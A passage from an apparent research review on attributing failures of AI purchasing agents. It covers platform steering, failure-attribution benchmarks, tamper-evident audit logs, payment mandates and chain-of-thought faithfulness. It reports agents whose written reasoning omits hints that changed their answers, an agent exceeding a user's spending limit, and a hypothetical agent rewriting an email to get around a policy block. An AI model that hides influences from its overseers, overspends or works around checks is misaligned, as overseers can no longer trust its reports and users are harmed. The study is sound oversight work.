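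Other recent work suggests that the effect depends on the agent's settings and may be small for some models. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 sessions by AI agents with field data on human shoppers. A low rank made the agents less likely to inspect a product, but the effect was smaller than for people. Position influenced the final choice mainly when the agents used little reasoning. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the value of the first slot as a percentage of the product's price. When prices were equal, all the models chose the first product about as often as possible. But the slot was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the price-sensitive models, compared with more than 80% to two models that paid little attention to price.

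The order in which an agent receives offers can affect its choice even when no platform is steering it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an offer. In a test with three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often regardless of its place in the search results, but they chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. In the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

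An agent that takes the first of several equally good offers does the customer no harm, but it may miss a better offer that arrives later, for example from a good hotel with a slow booking system. If the platform forwards offers as they arrive and has no biased data or promoted products, the error seems to be a model limit. The platform could still prevent the error by holding the offers and delivering them together, so the same question arises about who should have acted.

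*Magentic Marketplace* also separates bad searches from bad decisions by replacing one component with an ideal version. When given the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' benefit, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

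### The shortage of tests with biased data

None of these experiments directly tests biased data in the recommender. In *CAVEAT* the product records are always accurate, and only their presentation changes. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) comes closer by inserting false cues into the descriptions of inferior options, while controlling how much worse those options are. It finds that the cues can make a language model pass over the best option. But that model is itself the recommender, so the experiment does not follow an error from one company's data through its recommender to another company's agent.

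Few studies seem to have corrupted a recommender's training data or item records and then let a separate agent buy from its list. For the hotel example, such a study could train one recommender on complete prices and another on prices without the partner hotels' fees, then have a careful agent and a careless agent each book from both. If the earlier analysis of the booking is right, only the careless agent should overpay, and only when it books from the recommender trained on incomplete prices.

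Biased training data could be harder to detect than a missing fee. Suppose a recommender has learned from years of bookings that guests choose partner hotels, partly because the platform always displayed those hotels first. Correcting today's prices would not change what it has learned, so the agent would receive accurate listings in a skewed order. A platform that deliberately favored its partners could produce the same list. The preferential ranking test suggests how much damage such a list can do, but distinguishing biased data from deliberate favoritism would require access to the recommender and its training data.

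### From simulated shops to real bookings

Simulated shops cannot show how often agents make bad purchases on real platforms. Li and colleagues call their main test a stress test because it uses all eight kinds of steering at once and never promotes the best product. A real platform sometimes promotes a product that suits the user. But the researchers excluded fake reviews, invented discounts and other deceptive practices that agents may meet on real sites.

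The results also become outdated quickly. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never bought the best product in the steered retail shop, while GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a year newer, did so in 51.7% of runs. Platforms can adapt too, but the steering in *CAVEAT* is fixed, and the agents and businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* do not learn from past transactions. A platform that discovered how to steer the newest agents could reverse some of their progress.

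Real requests, such as planning a honeymoon, rarely have one indisputable answer that a program could check. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that a model's choice of product is not the same as a benefit to a person, and that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. It describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which persuasive conversation made participants choose sponsored e-books much more often. However, when participants could keep the book or take $1, the experiments found no significant decline in how much they valued their choice.

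An average is also hard to apply to one person's complaint. In *CAVEAT*, 82.7% of steered runs and 21.4% of control runs failed to end with the best product. Assuming steering never prevented a mistake, about 74% of the failures in the steered shops (61.3 of 82.7 points) would not have happened without it, and the other 26% would have happened anyway. The averages do not show which purchases belong to which group. The hotel guest has one booking, no matched control, and only the records that the agent and the companies happened to keep.

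## Whether a log shows which step caused a failure

After a real failure, an investigator usually has to work backward from the log of a single run, which researchers call failure attribution. A person or a program reads the log, then names the agent responsible and the earliest step that decided the outcome.

Most of this research uses systems in which several agents share a task. For example, a planning agent might instruct one agent that browses the web and another that writes code. Naming the responsible agent identifies one component of the system, and also a company if different companies supplied the agents.

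An agent's mistake can show up many steps after it was made. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes long runs in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this task into a benchmark called Who&When. Their definition of a decisive error applies the but-for test to a single step. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps proceeding correctly from there. Formally, let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ(i, t) is the run after a correction to agent i's action at step t, then the pair (i, t) is a decisive error when

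Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

Several mistakes may pass this test, as the missing fee and the missing check both did in the hotel example. Who&When then picks the earliest, which avoids double counting but puts all the responsibility on whoever made that mistake.

The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems that were trying to answer questions requiring work such as web research. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most 10 steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose runs can exceed 100 steps. Three experts divided the logs and spent about 84 hours labeling them. They discussed the 15% to 30% of labels they were unsure about until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work.

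Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find which agent and step caused a failure. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first decisive mistake it finds. In binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

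With GPT-4o, the all-at-once method identified the agent most accurately, averaging 53.5% correct. The step-by-step method was best at finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On short runs, the all-at-once method found the step less often than random guessing would have (about 13% against 19%), and on the longest runs all three methods scored close to zero.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Each was often wrong about individual runs, but across all the long runs it correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A travel company with thousands of complaints could use such a method to find the weakest component of its system.

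### Results with newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on Who&When in October 2026.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
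| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single run. Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the exact step because the same agent may act many times in a long run. In the original data, the web-browsing agent also made more of the decisive errors in long runs than any other agent, so a method could beat random guessing by always choosing that agent.

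Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to distinguish the failing step from the others. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With the best of three prompting methods, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the right step in 14.3% of short runs. A probe on the same model identified it in 47.6%, close to Opus 5's score. On long runs, prompting succeeded in 7.1% of cases and the probe in 28.6%. The researchers conclude that these models contain more information about the failing step than appears in their answers.

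The probes learned from labeled examples that the prompted models never saw, so part of that gap may come from the probes picking up where the annotators tended to place errors. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers connected the parts of the model that attend to the failing step with the parts that write the answer, a technique they call grafting. The Qwen model then named the right step itself in 30.2% of short runs and 10.7% of long ones, though the researchers still used labeled runs to help choose which parts to connect.

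A probe produces a step number without a reason. That may help an engineer decide where to look, but it would not satisfy a court or regulator that expects an explanation.

### When experts disagree

All these scores rely on the human labels being correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they are, using MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 failed runs. Three experts with at least five years' experience in AI reviewed every run independently. They marked each step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead.

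All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed about 60% of the time, partly because they had different ideas of how to do the task. In one example, an analyst blames an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start. The researchers conclude that a failed run often has no single correct explanation.

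The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, however, so two of them might agree about the worst mistake and still differ on several smaller ones. Agreement was better in the benchmark described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where annotators chose one component and one step. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

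Some of the Who&When labels also look doubtful. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When runs and found the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. In five, the fault lay in coordination between agents. In one of these, the planning agent told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 found the labeled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so doubtful labels probably explain some of the low scores on Who&When.

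The MP-Bench paper goes further and attributes the earlier poor results mainly to the demand for one right answer. The researchers asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The models clearly do much better than chance, but a score of 0.44 is still well short of matching the experts.

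### What follows for assigning responsibility

Two investigators can agree about everything in a log and still hold different companies responsible, because they use different rules for attributing failures. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues attribute it to the step at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and didn't, Chen and colleagues hold the later component responsible.

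The same log can support blaming either the platform or the agent for the $60 overcharge in the hotel example, depending on the rule. If the platform's reply counts as a step, the platform is responsible under the Who&When rule, because its reply omitted the fee before the agent failed to check. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the agent is responsible for paying $440 without checking, because the booking was still recoverable at checkout. For the whole booking, the responsible step under the Who&When rule would be the misread breakfast request, which came before both of the other errors but cost the guest only $30 of the $90.

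Expert testimony might not settle which step caused a failure. If qualified people disagree as often as they did in MP-Bench, each company can probably find an expert who blames a step that another company was responsible for. A court could require several independent experts to agree, but then no one would be held responsible for many failures. Experts would probably disagree less about simple errors. If a log contains both a $400 limit and a $440 payment, there is little to dispute, at least about whether the agent exceeded its limit.

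Automated verdicts are also too unreliable to decide individual cases. Opus 5 named the wrong step in about half of the short runs and almost two-thirds of the long ones. A company that had to pay because of such a verdict could fairly object. An investigator could still use the verdict to decide where to start reading the log.

### Checking steps and following their consequences

Researchers have tried to improve on simple prompting by giving the model more structure, such as constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Microsoft's *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generates these constraints automatically and checks every step against them. It lists the violations with the evidence for each, and a language model uses the list to choose the critical step. On 170 labeled failures from 11 kinds of task, AgentRx located that step 75% more accurately on average than earlier methods.

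Another approach, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), builds a graph of which steps used which earlier results, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, a browsing agent retrieves a correct table of top films, but a second agent overlooks one film when it compares two rankings, so the final answer is five instead of six. DeFA follows the table from step to step and finds that the error arose in the comparison.

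Deng and colleagues compared these methods on all 184 Who&When runs. With the language model GLM-5.2, the results were as follows.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx (constraints) | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| DeFA (dependencies) | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

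DeFA is only slightly better than the simplest method if an answer within three steps of the one that caused the failure is good enough, as it is for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway. An error of three steps matters more in a dispute, because the platform's offer and the agent's payment can be that close together.

DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with deliberately inserted errors. The other methods also scored far higher there. The labels are more trustworthy because the location of each inserted error is known, but these errors may also be easier to spot than ones that arise naturally.

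Small models can follow dependencies too. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. A plausible but wrong search term, for instance, can lead to a string of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately may blame the last retry. Their system, SOAP, gives every step a suspicion score based on a model's internal activations. It then passes some of the suspicion back to the earlier steps that the model's attention patterns link to it:

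final score of step i = own score + γ × weighted average score of the later steps that depend on it.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. It needs other failed runs to learn from, but nobody has to label the failing steps in them, though the researchers used some labeled runs to tune its settings.

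A third approach is to learn what successful runs look like and flag the steps in failed runs that differ, as a system called OAT does. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests with the same model, OAT found the step that caused the failure in only 16.7% of short runs and 10.1% of long ones, although it reached 56.5% on another benchmark. An unusual step may be harmless, and an agent can also fail by doing something that looks normal.

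Attribution is easier when a system has a fixed structure. Many businesses build workflows from preset blocks, or nodes, on platforms such as Dify and n8n. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called FlowFixer on 443 failures of such workflows. The tool writes checks for each node, and it identified the failing node correctly in 84.4% of cases. In 87.9% of those cases it also identified the type of cause, so it got both right in about 74% of all cases.

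One of those failures resembled the missing breakfast. A workflow for planning a summer trip to Iceland suggested activities unsuitable for summer and left out hotels. FlowFixer traced both problems to the node that divided the request into smaller tasks, whose instructions didn't require the model to preserve the user's travel constraints. A check of this kind could catch a dropped breakfast requirement, unless the model writing the check misread the request in the same way.

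FlowFixer also learns from earlier repairs and from the results of its own attempts. Without that experience, its accuracy in identifying the failing node fell to 55.1%. An investigator with one log from an unfamiliar system should expect accuracy closer to that.

### Rerunning from an altered step

A person or model that reads a log can only guess what would have happened if one step had been different. DoVer calls such a guess an "untested hypothesis" and tests it by running the system again. It picks a step that may have caused the failure, edits the instruction or plan at that point, keeps everything before it, and lets the system continue. If the run then succeeds, that supports the hypothesis, but if the system follows the edit and still fails, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

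This is stronger causal evidence because it compares two runs with the same history up to the edit. DoVer turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of assistant tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of math problems. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its hypotheses on the assistant tasks. In the tests on business workflows, DoVer identified 79.6% of the failing nodes. FAMAS, which reruns the whole task many times and looks for steps that tend to accompany failure, identified 51.3%.

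One successful rerun does not prove that the edited step caused the failure. The system might have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit, so an investigator should also repeat the run unchanged several times. A rewritten plan might also succeed because it steers the agent around a later problem, in which case its success does not show that the original plan was at fault. DoVer reports that several different edits could each repair the same failed run, which leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

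Rerunning is often impossible once an agent has acted in the real world. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file, so researchers cannot return to an earlier step and try again. A payment raises the same difficulty. If an investigator reran the hotel booking on the live site, the agent would see new prices and might buy a second room.

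The investigator could instead replay the platform's stored replies and stop before the payment. This would work for the missing check, because the log contains the checkout page with the $440 total. It would work less well for the breakfast mistake, because an agent that understood the request would send a different search, and the log has no reply to that search. The investigator would also need the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced.

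Oh and colleagues offer a method that needs no rerun. They compare how likely a model is to take an action after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, with how likely it was before:

score of an action = β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a positive constant. The step with the lowest score is the suspect. On long Who&When runs, this came close to the accuracy of a model that other researchers had trained specifically for failure attribution. It measures how a trained model rates the step, however, and does not test what another action would have led to.

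### How much fuller traces help

The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures from such logs. In the hotel example, a log of outputs would show that the agent searched for rooms without requiring breakfast, but it might not show whether the user's full message reached the part of the system that wrote the search.

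Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems, including the instructions, messages and tool results that each component received. Given these full traces, their best method that did not rerun any of the task identified the right component in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. When the method could also rerun parts of the task, it found the right step in 33%.

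In those tests, the method was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it found the decisive step in 26% of runs from full traces and 28% with reruns. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

Early errors were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive error came in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A misread request is usually an early error, because the agent interprets the request first.

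### Faults outside the agents

These benchmarks mostly attribute a failure to one of the agents and seldom allow for a fault in outside data or in the user's request. When a browsing agent failed to find something, the Who&When annotators sometimes had to visit the website to check whether it was there, but their label had to name an agent either way. FlowFixer's list of 16 causes is broader and includes network problems and service outages, but those two categories don't cover a platform that returns a wrong but believable price.

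A method that can only choose among agents would have to attribute the overcharge to the agent that accepted the $380 price or paid the $440 bill, which would favor the platform that left out the fee. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish biased data from a model limit.

The benchmarks also use tasks with a known correct answer, so it is clear when a run has failed. With a vaguer request, an investigator would first have to decide whether the purchase was a mistake.

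Researchers could test some of this by extending the approach of Who&When Pro. They could insert errors into a platform's prices or make a user's request ambiguous, without altering the agents, and count how often each method still attributes the failure to an agent.

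## What a decision trace must record and how far it can be trusted

No method for tracing failures could find a mistake that left no evidence in the log. An investigator would need a decision trace with at least seven entries to settle the dispute over the hotel booking.

| Entry | In the hotel booking | What the investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | Two nights under $400 in total, breakfast included | That the user required breakfast |
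| Agent's reading | Total under $400 required, breakfast optional | That the agent misread the request |
| Ranked list as received | Hotels in order, with prices, labels, platform, time and recommender version | That the platform listed the hotel at $380 |
| Options opened | Each page the agent viewed and its contents | Whether the agent saw the fee before checkout |
| Checks | Total not compared with limit | That the agent skipped the check |
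| Authority | User's card, $400 limit, no approval needed | Whether the agent exceeded its permission |
| Payment | $440, with the merchant and time | The size of the overcharge |

If the trace omits the ranked list, the overcharge looks like the agent's fault alone, because the trace shows that the agent paid $440 against a $400 limit but not the platform's part in the error. Checking the site later may not help, since the platform could have corrected the price by then. If the trace omits the user's words, the missing breakfast doesn't look like an error, because the booking matches the agent's reading of the request.

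The list of hotels in the trace has to include their order and labels. Li and colleagues showed that moving a product into a sponsored slot can make an agent buy it, and a list without order or labels would be the same before and after the move. The trace should also identify the agent's model, because a model update can change which position in a list the agent favors.

The skipped check is the hardest item to record because software usually logs the actions it takes, not the ones it omits. If the log contains no comparison of the total with the limit, either the agent never made one or the software never recorded it. To tell these cases apart, the payment software could record before every charge either the result of the comparison or that none was made.

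Even with all seven entries, the trace would not show why the platform's price was wrong. The hotel may have failed to send the fee, or the platform may have dropped it, and only their own records could show which happened.

### Five conditions for an audit

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless its records meet five conditions. An auditor must be able to reconstruct what the agent did (action recoverability), determine whether it followed a given rule (policy checkability), and trace each action back through the chain of agents and tools to the person who started it (responsibility attribution). The record must also include context, such as retries and approvals (lifecycle coverage), and it must be impossible to change unnoticed (evidence integrity).

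A log can record an agent's action without recording its context. Suppose an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and sends it. A log with only the final email omits the block and the first draft, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around the rule.

Nian and colleagues also distinguish a log's coverage from its fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary details that the log keeps for those actions. A log that lists all ten relevant steps of a booking but keeps one of four necessary details for each has 100% coverage and 25% fidelity.

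A single missing detail can make a rule impossible to check. If a field needed to decide whether an agent followed the rule is absent from every entry that could supply it, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". For example, checking that a payment did not exceed the user's limit requires both the charge and the limit. If a travel company never records the limit, it cannot check this rule for any of its bookings, no matter how many other entries it keeps.

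The proof takes a few lines, and the researchers say the result is not deep. But it means that before a company designs its log, it has to decide which rules it may later need to check, because later analysis cannot restore a field that nobody recorded. The result applies to rules that software can test, which excludes a rule that the agent should choose a hotel the user will like, since that rule has no list of required fields.

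Solozobov draws a related distinction between replaying a decision and judging it. An investigator using the same model, request and list of hotels might reproduce the $440 booking exactly, but that would not show whether the list was complete or whether the agent should have checked the total.

### Making changes detectable

A company facing thousands of $90 claims has a motive to edit its log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing protects their contents. Levels 2 and 3 add hash chains and digital signatures.

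A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(entry i, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the code stored with entry i. Suppose someone changes "breakfast included" to "no breakfast needed" in the first entry. The first code no longer matches, and if the culprit recalculates it, the second one fails, and so on to the end of the log.

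However, someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every code. The chain exposes the change only if another party holds one of the original codes, or if the log carries a digital signature that this person cannot reproduce. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text.

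A signature shows who vouches for a record but not that the record is true. A travel company could sign a false entry, or rewrite its log and sign it again if nobody else has a copy. A late signature is weaker still because, as Nian and colleagues point out, it cannot show that nobody altered the log before it was signed. The hotel guest would be best protected if the company sent the latest code to an outside party as soon as the agent pays.

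### The cost of logging and the recovery of lost logs

Good logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that sits between an agent's model and its tools. It checks each tool call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It reliably records which program made a call, but only part of the chain of agents behind that call.

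The researchers also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and report 617 security findings, 269 of which they classify as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

That is plausible, but the scan did not measure the quality of any log. The scanner can also raise many false alarms. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the scanner produced 680 raw findings and automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those 615 arose because OpenClaw trusts its plug-ins by design. The 617 figure is therefore weak evidence about how well these projects could explain an agent's mistake.

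If a log is missing, an auditor can sometimes recover part of it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that subtly changes each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can work out which agent wrote which part of a finished text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. That accuracy is too low to decide who should pay for an error. The method also can't recover a price or a spending limit that left no trace in the text.

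All three tools come from the same research group, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

### Recording who had authority

Many agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, which makes it harder to tell who authorized a payment. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a framework that turns rules into checks that software runs before, during and after an agent's actions. It also requires every entry in the trace to include six facts, which together form an attribution tuple:

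α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩.

Suppose the travel company's booking agent chooses the hotel and a separate payment agent makes the payment.

| Field | Meaning | In the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| P | The chain from the user to the last agent | User, booking agent, payment agent |
| Planner | The agent that chose the action | Booking agent |
| Executor | The agent that used the tool | Payment agent |
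| Tool | The tool used | Card payment service |
| Auth | The permission common to the whole chain | Up to $400 |
| C_eval | The rules evaluated, with their results | None |

The permission in the fifth field is the intersection of everyone's permissions. The user allows $400. Even if the company allows its booking agent $1,000 and its payment agent $5,000, the payment agent may spend only $400 on this user's behalf. Adding another agent to the chain can lower that amount but never raise it. The $440 charge was therefore unauthorized, although the payment agent's own limit would have allowed it.

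An auditor can find the skipped check from the last field, provided they also know which rules should have applied. Besanson keeps the trace as a tree, with each agent's entries attached to the step that called that agent. A summary such as "the system booked a hotel" would not show whether the booking agent had dropped the breakfast requirement or had passed it to another agent that ignored it.

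In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, run with 50 random seeds, the framework prevented every violation of the strict rules when the checks were exact. The simulation did not test whether the trace would help settle a dispute. The chain starts with the user and follows the agents, so it does not show where the platform got the $380 price.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payment protocols for agents already produce some of this evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what someone authorized. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate authorizes a purchase and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that process it. The merchant signs the checkout, and both mandates contain a hash of that checkout, so nobody can use them for a different purchase.

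Under AP2, a user who is present for the purchase reviews and approves the final checkout. A user who won't be present signs an open mandate beforehand, which contains constraints such as a maximum price. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check that it satisfies the constraints.

A signed limit of $400, like the payment check in the Mastercard trial, would have stopped the $440 charge. If the payment had still gone through, the signed limit and checkout would prove that it broke the user's terms.

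AP2 would not have caught the missing breakfast either, because it does not govern how the agent decides what the user wants before drafting the mandate. If the user signs without noticing the omission, every signature is valid and the hotel has strong evidence that the user authorized a room without breakfast. The mandate could then make the user's claim harder to prove.

A mandate also does not explain why the agent chose a hotel, because it does not include the other offers or their order. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that a valid signed cart may contain either the product the user wanted or one that a merchant's description persuaded the agent to buy.

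*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) sorts signed and unsigned records by the claims they can support. An agent's own log shows only that the agent reports having seen certain terms. An offer signed by the merchant shows that the merchant committed to those terms. A copy made by an independent witness can show that the merchant displayed them at a particular time, and a payment company's record can establish the amount and the recipient.

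In a pilot with four large merchants, the researchers found only the weakest kind of evidence before purchase. Wherever a merchant's terms were clear enough to check against the buyer's request, the agent's own record was the only proof of them. One merchant, a hotel, mentioned a mandatory nightly fee for its website's default dates but not for the test dates. An investigator who reloaded that page with different dates could easily misjudge what the agent had seen.

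Independent witnesses might have trouble accessing merchants' pages. Three of the four merchants in the pilot blocked their offer pages to software that openly identified itself as automated. The pilot tested each merchant with a single request, and one AI assistant did all the rating. The pilot also stopped before checkout, so there were no purchase receipts to examine.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones

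Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a decision trace can include this text. The text may look like the best explanation of why the agent chose a particular hotel. To test such explanations, researchers give a model a hint and, when the hint changes its answer, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same types of hint to test 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it had changed, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

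The rates depend heavily on the method and the kind of hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, perhaps because the hints were more obvious, the model had changed or the judge was more lenient. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that involved unethically obtained information, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

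A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A user who asks an agent why it chose a hotel may therefore get an explanation that omits something in the agent's own reasoning. The company running the agent may not have the full reasoning either. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

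Agents get much of their information from tools, such as a platform's search function, and this seems to make their reasoning less informative. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as their political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. The researchers then calculated

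(answers that follow the preference and whose reasoning states the decision to do so) / (all answers that follow the preference).

This share was lower for tool replies in every model. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model was also less likely to state its decision when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when it received a summary.

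Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues measured how often a model followed a preference without saying so. For example, if half of a model's answers follow the preference and its reasoning mentions this in 60% of those, the model follows it silently in 20% of all answers. Asking models to credit their sources narrowed the gap between user messages and tool replies in seven models. Qwen 3.5's gap narrowed mostly because it disclosed the influence of user messages less often. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

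An agent receives a platform's ranked list as a tool reply, so its reasoning may well leave out the ranking's influence. This has not been shown directly, because Gema and colleagues used opinion questions rather than purchases, and the hidden influence was a person's preference rather than a hotel's position in a list. Neither they nor Young tested the leading closed models, which could behave differently.

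Experimenters can find unstated influences by changing the input. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does this automatically for seven models and three kinds of decision. It varies one feature at a time and looks for features that change the decision but do not appear in the reasoning. It found effects of race and gender in hiring, and also of Spanish fluency and formal writing. An investigator could similarly test whether a hotel's position influenced the booking agent by reversing the list and running the agent many times.

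Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests making stated reasons easier to test by having an agent record, with every important choice, what would have made it choose differently. The booking agent might write that it picked the hotel because the total was under $400 and would have rejected it otherwise. The checkout page showed $440 and the agent still paid, so that claim was false. Lumbroso supports the idea with a few projects, mostly personal ones, and not with a controlled experiment. The test also shows only whether the model's stated reason predicts its behavior, not what the model computed.

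The record of an agent's actions is more reliable, provided the software around the model writes it and the model cannot leave anything out. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *From Features to Actions* that traces helped them locate agents' failures, while methods that estimate each input's influence did not do so reliably. Inconsistent tracking of a task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

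An investigator can also check the agent's stated reasons against its actions. If the agent wrote that breakfast was optional and searched without the breakfast filter, it is fairly certain that it misread the request. But if the agent wrote that it chose the hotel for its location, and the trace contains no search or page view about location, the investigator has little reason to believe it.

### Who holds the log

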